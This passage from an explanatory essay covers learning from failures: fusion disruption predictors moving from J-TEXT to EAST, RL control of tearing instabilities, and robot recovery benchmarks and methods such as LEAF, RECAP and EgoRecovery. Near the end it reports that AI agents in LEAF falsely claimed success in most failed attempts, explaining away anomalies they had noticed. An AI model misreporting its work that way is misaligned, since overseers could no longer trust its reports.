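| 0 | 1.57 | 33.2 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 19.8 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 9.4 |

Even without any EAST data, the error was about 21 times as high before the disruption as during normal operation. This is good evidence that a detector from one machine can detect an approaching disruption on another. But error levels shifted as the detector adapted to EAST. Errors during normal operation in the first two shots were higher than errors just before a disruption in some later shots, so no single threshold could work for all of them.

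With the threshold from J-TEXT, the alarm went off as soon as the first EAST shot began. This is the kind of pessimism that offline learners use, and it is cautious only in that the alarm could not miss a disruption. Dormido-Canto and colleagues note that a predictor can reach a 100% success rate by predicting a disruption on every shot, but such a predictor would also prevent the machine from running.

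False alarms at the start of every shot could even prevent the detector from improving. After a false alarm, Ai and colleagues' method can train only on the normal samples recorded before the alarm, so the detector would have hardly any examples of normal operation to learn from.

The software adjusts the detector's alarm threshold after each shot. The threshold is normally the larger of 2 × m and m + 8 × s, where m is the average error in the normal part of the last shot and s is its standard deviation. If m is 0.10 and s is 0.02, the options are 0.20 and 0.26, so the threshold is 0.26. When an alarm goes off at the start of a shot, operators check the machine. If they decide that the new conditions are normal, the software raises the threshold for the next shot. People therefore judge whether unfamiliar conditions are safe, and if they wrongly decide that they are, the detector becomes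 less sensitive to a real danger.

The same problem returned at shot 201, when EAST's operators reversed the direction of its main magnetic field. The detector's error in normal operation jumped, then fell again as it trained on shots with the new field. Researchers keep trying new things on a research machine, so the problem will keep recurring.

Over the whole test, the detector caught 85.88% of disruptions at least 20 milliseconds ahead, with false alarms on 6.15% of normal shots. A version trained on plenty of EAST data caught 86.00%, with false alarms on 3.50%. Starting with almost no EAST data led to few extra misses but about three-quarters more false alarms.

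None of the disruptions went undetected. In 12.35% of them, the alarm came too late because the warning signs lasted less than 20 milliseconds. In another 1.76%, the alarm went off at the start of the shot, which Ai and colleagues count as a failure. A faster mitigation system would help with the late alarms, but more training data won't.

### When a good alarm hides the evidence

A predictor that works also reduces the number of disruptions in the records. In Ai and colleagues' method, if an alarm ends a shot in time, that shot provides no pre-disruption samples for later training, so the detector learns about disruptions mainly from those it failed to stop. Kates-Harbeck and colleagues had the same problem with later JET data. The mitigation system had ended many shots well before any disruption, so nobody can know which of them would have disrupted, just as intensive care obscured the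 risk to pneumonia patients.

False alarms are just as hard to identify. On a live machine, every alarm ends the shot, so a false alarm looks the same as one that prevented a disruption. Vega and colleagues retrain only after misses partly for this reason. An operator who counted every alarm as a success would never notice that a predictor was too sensitive.

Researchers know the false alarm rate for APODIS because its alarms at first triggered nothing, which let them compare the alarms with what happened next. ITER could do the same at low power. At full power, ignoring an alarm to find out whether it was right would risk the damage the alarm is meant to prevent.

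### Preparing for a machine that has never run

To predict disruptions accurately without any disruption data from the new machine, *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation* (2026) proposes simulating what that machine's sensors would record, then adjusting the model so that it treats simulated and real measurements alike. It describes this use of simulation as barely explored. As with simulated chemical plants, the simulation can contain only the faults that its equations produce, and physicists' models of disruptions are still incomplete.

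HL-3, a new Chinese tokamak, lets researchers test disruption predictors while the machine is still changing. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on implementing a predictor there in a "drifting data environment". Such tests are closer to ITER's situation than replaying shots from a mature machine, although HL-3 is much smaller and can tolerate more mistakes.

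### Steering away from an instability

A predictor only decides when to end a shot. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo and colleagues (2024) trained a policy that tries to keep the plasma out of danger so that the shot can continue. They tested it on DIII-D against the tearing instability, in which magnetic field lines inside the plasma break and let some of the plasma escape. In their conference abstract, they call this instability the leading cause of disruptions and compare the task to avoiding an obstacle that is hard to see coming.

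Researchers first trained a neural network on past shots, including some with tearing instabilities, to estimate how likely tearing was in the near future. A reinforcement learning algorithm then practised on this network instead of the real machine. It learned to keep the pressure high, which fusion needs, while keeping the predicted risk of tearing low.

Suppose the policy's score rises with pressure but turns negative if the predicted risk exceeds 50%. If one setting has a predicted risk of 20% and another, with slightly higher pressure, has a predicted risk of 60%, the policy will choose the first. A network trained only on calm shots would probably have predicted almost no risk for either, and the policy would have chosen the second. The policy is cautious because the log contained failures, whereas the hopper in the offline learning experiments stayed upright because its learner avoided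 anything missing from the log.

In the experiment, the controller kept the plasma on a stable path as conditions changed, while maintaining the high-performance state that operators wanted. Seo and colleagues say that this is difficult with traditional preprogrammed control. According to GlobalSpec's *Taming tokamak plasma with AI*, the controller could forecast tearing up to 300 milliseconds ahead, ten times the warning that ITER's mitigation system needs. Existing methods, by contrast, suppress a tearing instability after it has formed, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *AI Tackles Disruptive Tearing Instability in Fusion Plasma*.

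This was a closed-loop test on a real plasma, so it is stronger evidence than a good score on old shots. But the controller was trained on tearing instabilities from DIII-D itself, and the machine could withstand another if the controller made a mistake. A controller for ITER would have to start with data on instabilities from other machines or simulations.

Errors in the predictor would also matter more for a controller than for a mitigation system. When a mitigation system misses a disruption, it fails to reduce damage that was coming anyway. A controller searches for settings with high pressure and low predicted risk, so it will tend to find settings where the predicted risk is too low, and it could steer a healthy plasma into an instability.

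## Robots taught by remote control, with and without their mistakes

A robot arm that drops a cup usually does little damage, so researchers can record as many robot failures as they have time for, which they could not do with a fusion reactor. Most robot policies still learn almost entirely from successes, partly because of how people teach them.

The usual method is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control while software records the camera images and the commands. For *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) used the SO-101, a cheap open-source arm, to record 100 demonstrations for each of four tasks, including packing snacks into a box and putting a pen in a holder. They used the recordings to train four policies, three of which were vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA takes in camera images and a written instruction,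 and outputs movements. Developers train it on recordings from many robots, then fine-tune it by training it further on demonstrations of a particular task.

If an operator closes the gripper beside a cup, lifts nothing and gives up, a policy that clones the recording learns to close the gripper beside the cup. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), a robotics company's account of its training method, notes that a policy that simply copied a robot's own attempts would also keep making the same mistakes. Throwing away failed recordings avoids this problem, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *WorldGuide* that current robot policies rely almost exclusively on successful demonstrations. But the discarded recordings also show what a missed grasp looks like and what follows it.

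### Forty tasks with a hidden trap

*LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests what robots do when the obvious approach fails. It has 40 simulated tabletop tasks, each with at least one trap that is hard to see. In one, a key turns in only one direction. In another, a card is too thin to pick up while it lies flat, so the robot has to slide it to the edge of a board first. In a third, a nearly invisible lid covers one of the boxes the robot has to fill. For every version of every task, the researchers checked that a scripted policy succeeds if it accounts for the trap and fails if it doesn't.

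They fine-tuned four robot policies on 511 successful runs, and also tested general-purpose AI models that control the arm by issuing commands. Each had up to three attempts:

| Policy | Type | Solved at the first attempt | Solved within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | General AI agent | 50.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General AI agent | 47.5% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | General AI agent | 7.5% | 24.2% |
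| DM0.5-MEM | Fine-tuned robot policy | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| OpenWAM-α | Fine-tuned robot policy | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| π0.5 | Fine-tuned robot policy | 6.5% | 22.6% |
| FastWAM | Fine-tuned robot policy | 6.5% | 6.5% |

The agents tried three versions of each of the 40 tasks, while the fine-tuned policies tried one new version of 31 of them. This difference explains very little of the gap, because LEAF's results by category imply that GPT-6 Astra solved 47 of the 93 versions of those 31 tasks (50.5%) at the first attempt. The differences among the fine-tuned policies are less reliable, because their first-attempt scores correspond to only two to five solved tasks.

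The best agents often made mistakes, but they corrected many of them. GPT-6 Astra made and corrected at least one error in 87% of its first-attempt successes, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 68%. They also had much more time for reasoning. A typical GPT-6 Astra run used more than four million tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), which would be too slow for many real jobs.

The fine-tuned policies did little better in scenes they had trained on. Of 62 such scenes, π0.5 solved six at the first attempt and DM0.5-MEM solved 11, so unfamiliar scenes were not the main problem. In the failures that Xie and colleagues inspected, the policy strayed slightly from the recorded movements and couldn't get back, a problem known as compounding errors.

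Their training data may have contained some recoveries, because the 511 runs came from AI agents rather than human operators, and the agents' successes often included repairs. If so, a few recoveries scattered through successful recordings weren't enough.

### Starting from a real failure

LIBERO is a standard set of simulated robot tasks on which the best policies now succeed almost every time. To create a harder test, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (*LIBERO-Recover*, 2026) ran several policies on LIBERO, stored 2,178 situations in which something had gone wrong, and then started policies from those situations.

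All six policies they tested did less than half as well as on the ordinary tasks. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, succeeds in 94.5% to 98.4% of runs on the four ordinary task sets, but completed only 16% to 33% of tasks after a failure. The results depended on how much the failure had changed. These are the figures for OpenVLA-OFT on one of the four sets:

| What the robot has to do after the failure | Success |
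|---|---|
| Try the same action again | 56.4% |
| Adjust the action because the object has moved a little | 41.9% |
| Restore the object first, for example by repositioning a displaced bowl | 25.1% |
| Clear away something else that is now in the way | 7.9% |

On the largest set, LIBERO-100, none of the six policies recovered from a failure of the last kind. Part of the overall drop arises because Liu and colleagues chose situations in which one of these policies, or a similar one, had already failed. The decline from one row to the next is more informative. The policies can often repeat or adjust a movement, but they rarely carry out an extra step that wasn't part of the original task.

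Yu and Qiu found related problems on their real arm. They sorted failures into unstable grasps, repeated movements that achieve nothing, lack of precision, and continuing after a failed step, such as moving an empty gripper to the target. Over 320 trials, most failures came from poorly executed movements, and some policies recovered much more often than others. The SO-101 has imprecise motors, so it probably drifts from the demonstrations more often than an expensive robot would.

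### What a robot can learn from a missed cup

If a policy is trained to copy a recording of the gripper missing the cup, it learns the mistake. The recording can instead train a separate network to give a low score to closing the gripper beside the cup, and the network's scores can then steer the policy toward other actions. But the policy can't learn from that low score what to do once the gripper has closed on nothing. For that it needs a recording in which the operator misses, opens the gripper, moves it two centimetres and tries again.

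A single attempt often includes both good and bad actions. The robot may have found the cup, approached it at the right speed and stopped at the right height before missing it. An engineer who throws away the whole recording loses the good actions too.

### Labelling whole attempts as failures

The simplest way to use failed attempts is to label them. Xie and colleagues trained two of their robot policies on successful and failed runs together, adding "Outcome: success" or "Outcome: failure" to each instruction. In the tests, they gave every instruction the success label, hoping that the policies had learned both kinds of behaviour and would produce the successful kind.

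| Policy | Training runs | New scenes solved at the first attempt, out of 31 | New scenes solved within three attempts, out of 31 | Familiar scenes solved within three attempts, out of 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 30,000 steps | Successes only | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| π0.5, 30,000 steps | Successes and failures | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| π0.5, 50,000 steps | Successes only | 2 | 7 | 13 |
| π0.5, 50,000 steps | Successes and failures | 1 | 2 | 10 |
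| DM0.5-MEM | Successes only | 5 | 6 | 14 |
| DM0.5-MEM | Successes and failures | 0 | 1 | 6 |

Adding failures helped in only one comparison, by a single scene, and usually made the policy worse. However, Xie and colleagues kept the total amount of training the same, so each failed run replaced a successful one. The policies may have done worse because they saw fewer good examples, and the experiment can't separate this from any harm done by the failures themselves. In the full collection of runs Xie and colleagues released, failures outnumber successes by more than two to one.

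The labels were also crude. If the robot did everything right until it dropped the object at the end, the failure label applied to the whole run.

### How RECAP labels each action

Physical Intelligence has a method called RECAP that labels individual stretches of an attempt. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe it in detail. After training a VLA on demonstrations, they improve it in rounds:

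1. The robot tries the task many times. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network, the value function, learns from all the data so far to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. A failed attempt counts as a very long one.
3. Software uses these predictions to work out whether each action made things better or worse than expected. This difference is the action's advantage.
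4. The policy trains on everything, good and bad, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to its input.
5. When the robot works, its input always has the positive label.

The advantage of an action over the next N steps is

A = (rewards during those N steps) + V(after) − V(before)

where V is the value function's estimate. Every step costs 1 point, so V is minus the expected number of remaining steps, adjusted for the chance of failure.

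Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot making espresso. It grips the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee, at the wrong angle and later can't fit it into the machine. The failure appears at the machine, but the mistake was in the grip. With invented values and ten-step stretches, the calculation might look like this:

| What the robot does | V before | V after | Advantage | Label |
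|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grips the portafilter at a good angle | −100 | −85 | −10 − 85 + 100 = +5 | Positive |
| Grips it at a bad angle | −100 | −250 | −10 − 250 + 100 = −160 | Negative |
| Pushes it against the machine without progress | −250 | −250 | −10 − 250 + 250 = −10 | Negative |
| Lets go and grips it again properly | −250 | −90 | −10 − 90 + 250 = +150 | Positive |

The bad grip gets by far the worst score, although nothing had visibly gone wrong yet. The second grip gets a positive label even if the robot later spills the coffee and the attempt fails. (The example puts the dividing line at zero, whereas Amin and colleagues set a different threshold for each task.)

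The operator's corrections always get the positive label. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable if experts' corrections are always good, but they warn that taking over disrupts the task and that even experts' corrections vary in quality.

Corrections can also make the value function too optimistic. Suppose an operator catches a cup just before it falls and the attempt then succeeds. If such recordings count as successes, the value function learns that a slipping cup usually ends well, much as intensive care made asthma look safe in the pneumonia records. Including attempts without an operator reduces this error, because the cup falls in some of them.

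### Espresso, laundry and boxes

Amin and colleagues measured success rates and throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. These are the changes after training on the robot's own attempts:

| Task | Time limit | Throughput | Success or failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Up 50% after two rounds | More than 90% success after one round |
| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | More than doubled | Failures about halved, success still below 90% |
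| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | More than doubled | Failures about halved, success above 90% |
| Assembling and labelling boxes | 600 seconds | Doubled after two rounds, after a drop in the first | About 90% success in both folding and labelling |

Physical Intelligence reports a larger gain for espresso in its own post than in the paper, saying the success rate more than doubled. If the final rate was above 90%, failures fell by much more than the half reported in the paper.

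The robot's attempts clearly helped, but the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the failures. Each round also added successes, and the box task added 360 attempts with human corrections to 600 without. A comparison on the simpler laundry task comes closer to isolating the effect of failures. Amin and colleagues gave the same recordings to another method, advantage-weighted regression, which largely ignores bad actions instead of labelling them. With this method, the robot had a reasonable success rate but worked much more slowly. This suggests that keeping the bad actions with a label is better than leaving them out, although the two methods also started from slightly different models.

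The clearest evidence comes from a test in which the robot had to fold one orange T-shirt with the collar facing up. Every attempt started from an arrangement in which the earlier policy often got this wrong. The policy learned to avoid this mistake from its own labelled attempts, with no human corrections or new demonstrations, and after two rounds of 600 attempts it succeeded 97% of the time.

That works because the mistake was common. RECAP can label only failures that occurred, and a mistake that happens once in 10,000 attempts would have about an 11% chance of appearing in 1,200 attempts.

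Other developers have started to use RECAP. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), for example, adapts it to a different VLA for humanoid robots in shops.

### Showing the way out by hand

Recording recoveries by teleoperation is slow because someone has to put the robot into a convincing failure, check it, steer the robot out of it and reset everything. In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead arranged objects as if a robot had just failed, then filmed themselves from their own point of view as they fixed the problem by hand. An operator produced 516.5 usable recoveries per hour this way, compared with 49.0 by teleoperation.

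A hand doesn't move like a gripper, so the robot can't copy the recordings directly. EgoRecovery uses them only to teach the robot whether the scene needs a correction and roughly how large the remaining correction is. The robot learns which direction to move and how to make contact from a smaller number of teleoperated recoveries.

Ge and colleagues tested real robots on four tasks, including stacking cubes and putting a brush in a cup. Each figure in the table is an average over 80 trials:

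| Training recordings | Success from a normal start | Success from a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50 robot successes | 37.5% | 0% |
| The same plus 300 human successes | 45.0% | 0% |
| The same 50 plus 300 human recoveries | 42.5% | 8.8% |
| The same 50 plus 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| 50 robot successes, 50 robot recoveries and 300 human successes | 63.8% | 65.0% |
| 50 robot successes, 50 robot recoveries and 300 human recoveries, simply mixed | 71.2% | 71.2% |
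| The same recordings with EgoRecovery | 80.0% | 85.0% |

The first four rows match almost exactly what brittle ignorance predicts. Adding 300 human successes left recovery at zero, while adding 50 robot recoveries raised it to 52.5%. The robot recoveries also doubled the amount of robot data, but this alone is unlikely to explain an increase from 0 to 42 recoveries in 80 trials. Ordinary successes helped recovery only when the policy also had examples of recovering.

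Human recordings could replace some of the robot recordings, but not all. Ge and colleagues estimate that 300 human recoveries take about as much operator time to record as 30 robot recoveries. A policy trained with 80 robot recoveries recovered in 60.0% of trials, while one trained with 50 robot and 300 human recoveries, which took about the same operator time, recovered in 85.0%. Replacing too many robot recordings made the results worse again.

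The results in LIBERO-Recover are less encouraging. Four operators recorded 3,184 recoveries in simulation, and Liu and colleagues added them to the training data of two policies. The recovery rate rose from 17.8% to 21.2% for one policy. For the other, the average across the four task sets rose from 23.0% to 25.4%, though the paper's text gives the starting figure as 20.8%. Success on ordinary LIBERO tasks hardly changed.

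The difference may come from the kinds of failure tested. Ge and colleagues tested their robots on new examples of the same kinds of failure they had demonstrated. LIBERO-Recover covers 130 tasks, and its test situations came from real errors that the recovery training hadn't used. Recovery data seem to help a great deal with failures like those in the recordings and much less with others. People can stage only the failures they think of, as with ChauffeurNet's invented swerves.

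Two changes that require no recordings of failure also improved recovery in LIBERO-Recover. One was to give the policy an image of the scene as it was at the start of the task, to compare with the current scene. This raised OpenVLA-OFT's recovery rate to 26.8%, slightly more than the recovery recordings did. The other was to let the robot look at the scene more often by carrying out fewer actions per block. Recovery fell as the number of actions per block rose from four to 32. In theory, committing to several actions at a time can limit the growth of small errors, but it also delays the robot's response to a larger one.

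### Using collisions only as a warning

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, used failures to score actions but not as examples to copy. Their robot has to cross a cluttered room without a map, using a laser scanner. They collected 200,000 simulated samples, 90% from successful trips and 10% from trips that ended in a collision.

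Their offline learner has two parts. The first estimates how good each action is and trains on both kinds of trip, like the networks that learn from recorded deaths in dead-end discovery. The second is the policy, which copies actions from the successful trips only and gives each one a weight of

exp(β × A)

where A is the action's estimated advantage and β sets how strongly the weights respond to it. If the robot passed close to a corner where other trips ended in a crash, that action gets a lower estimate, so the policy copies it less.

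Simply mixing the data can do harm because a weight of this form is never zero. With β = 1, the value used in the study, an action with an advantage of −2 still counts about 14% as much as an average one. If collisions are among the actions to copy, the policy learns to imitate each of them slightly.

| Training method | Collisions | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning of successful trips | 13.1% | 82.2% |
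| Offline learning from successful trips | 12.3% | 83.3% |
| Offline learning from all trips mixed together | 14.8% | 80.8% |
| Collisions used only for the estimates | 10.9% | 85.3% |

The order of the results supports the idea, but the spread in most of these collision rates is around three percentage points, so the differences could be partly chance. The last two rows also differ in the proportion of collisions in the data, not just in how the collisions were used. Collisions made up only 1.5% of the samples used to train the estimates in the last row, compared with 10% of the mixed data. On two real robots, the policy with separate roles avoided collisions where others crashed or got stuck, though Wang and colleagues report few of these runs.

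### Teaching the boundary

A score is useful only if it can distinguish a good action from a bad one that looks almost the same. If a gripper closes a centimetre to one side of a cup, most of the picture looks just as it would in a successful grasp. A model trained only on successes may predict that the cup will rise with the gripper.

WorldGuide tries to correct this. Liu and colleagues, largely the same team that built LIBERO-Recover, first train a model on successful and failed runs to predict how a scene will change. They then pair each successful stretch with the most similar-looking failed stretch from the same task, taken from around the moment the failure began, and train the model further so that its predictions for the two differ more. They use the model only while training the policy, to score its proposed actions and penalise those whose predicted results differ from a successful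 demonstration.

They added these steps one at a time on 12 simulated tasks from a benchmark called RoboTwin:

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Policy without a prediction model | 80.1% |
| Prediction model trained on successes | 82.4% |
| Prediction model trained on successes and failures | 83.0% |
| The same with matched pairs | 85.7% |

Adding failures raised success by 0.6 points, and matching them with similar successes added another 2.7. The matching probably keeps the model from relying on irrelevant differences between the two, such as how objects are arranged.

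On a real robot, WorldGuide succeeded in 11 of 60 trials on three difficult placement tasks, compared with seven for each of two other policies. The four extra successes could easily be due to chance. All three policies often repeated the same unsuccessful movement after their first error. We would expect this from a method that teaches a policy which actions to avoid but gives it no examples of what to do after a mistake.

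### Remembering the last attempt

AI agents can also use a failure without training, by keeping a record of it in memory. In LEAF, Claude Opus 5.5 failed its first attempt in 57 of the 102 cases where the scene could be reset. With the full history of earlier attempts, it solved 36 of these within two more tries. Fresh agents without the record solved 14, so most of the benefit came from the record rather than the extra tries.

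The record was much less useful when the agent misunderstood what had gone wrong. In one task, a card tipped off a shelf because one end was weighted. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 pulled out the same end again in 10 of 11 retries. In the task with the transparent lid, none of four agents removed the lid in 36 attempts. When the researchers told them the cause, fresh agents solved the card task every time, and Opus 5.5 solved the lid task in three of four tries.

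Some agents also failed to report a problem they had noticed. On two tasks with subtle failures, they claimed success in 85% of failed attempts. In most of their false claims, the two leading agents had noticed something odd, such as a gripper that stopped too high, and explained it away.

### When the first mistake is final

Nearly all of these failures are reversible. Most involve dropped, misplaced or jammed objects, and most of RECAP's failures in box assembly were timeouts. LIBERO-Recover includes a situation only if the robot can still complete the task. The navigation study comes closest to real accidents, but its recorded collisions happened in a simulator and involved a small robot with a top speed of half a metre per second. These studies therefore provide little evidence about robots that could scald a child or cut through a gas pipe.

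Recovery data can't help with harm that nobody can undo, because there is no recovery to record. In those cases a robot can only learn to avoid the action that causes the harm, from scored failures or from matched pairs. The evidence for those methods is weaker than for recovery demonstrations, since it consists of a few points in simulation and a handful of real trials.

The same problem affects LEAF's three-attempt scores. GPT-6 Astra solved 86.7% of the cases within three attempts, but a robot that causes irreversible harm doesn't get another attempt. Even the first-attempt score of 50.0% depends mostly on repairing errors, since only 6.7% of the cases were completed without one. Many of the errors were harmless and the traps are designed to provoke them, so 6.7% is too pessimistic for ordinary work, though it would be the relevant score if every error were irreversible.

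Xie and colleagues also tried giving an agent a short set of written rules. One rule was to make a small, reversible test, such as slowly lowering a closed gripper to feel for a surface, before doing anything it couldn't easily undo. With these rules, GPT-6.1-Sol's success within three attempts rose from 75.0% to 90.0%. Its first-attempt success rose only from 47.5% to 52.5%, a difference of six cases out of 120 that may be due to chance.
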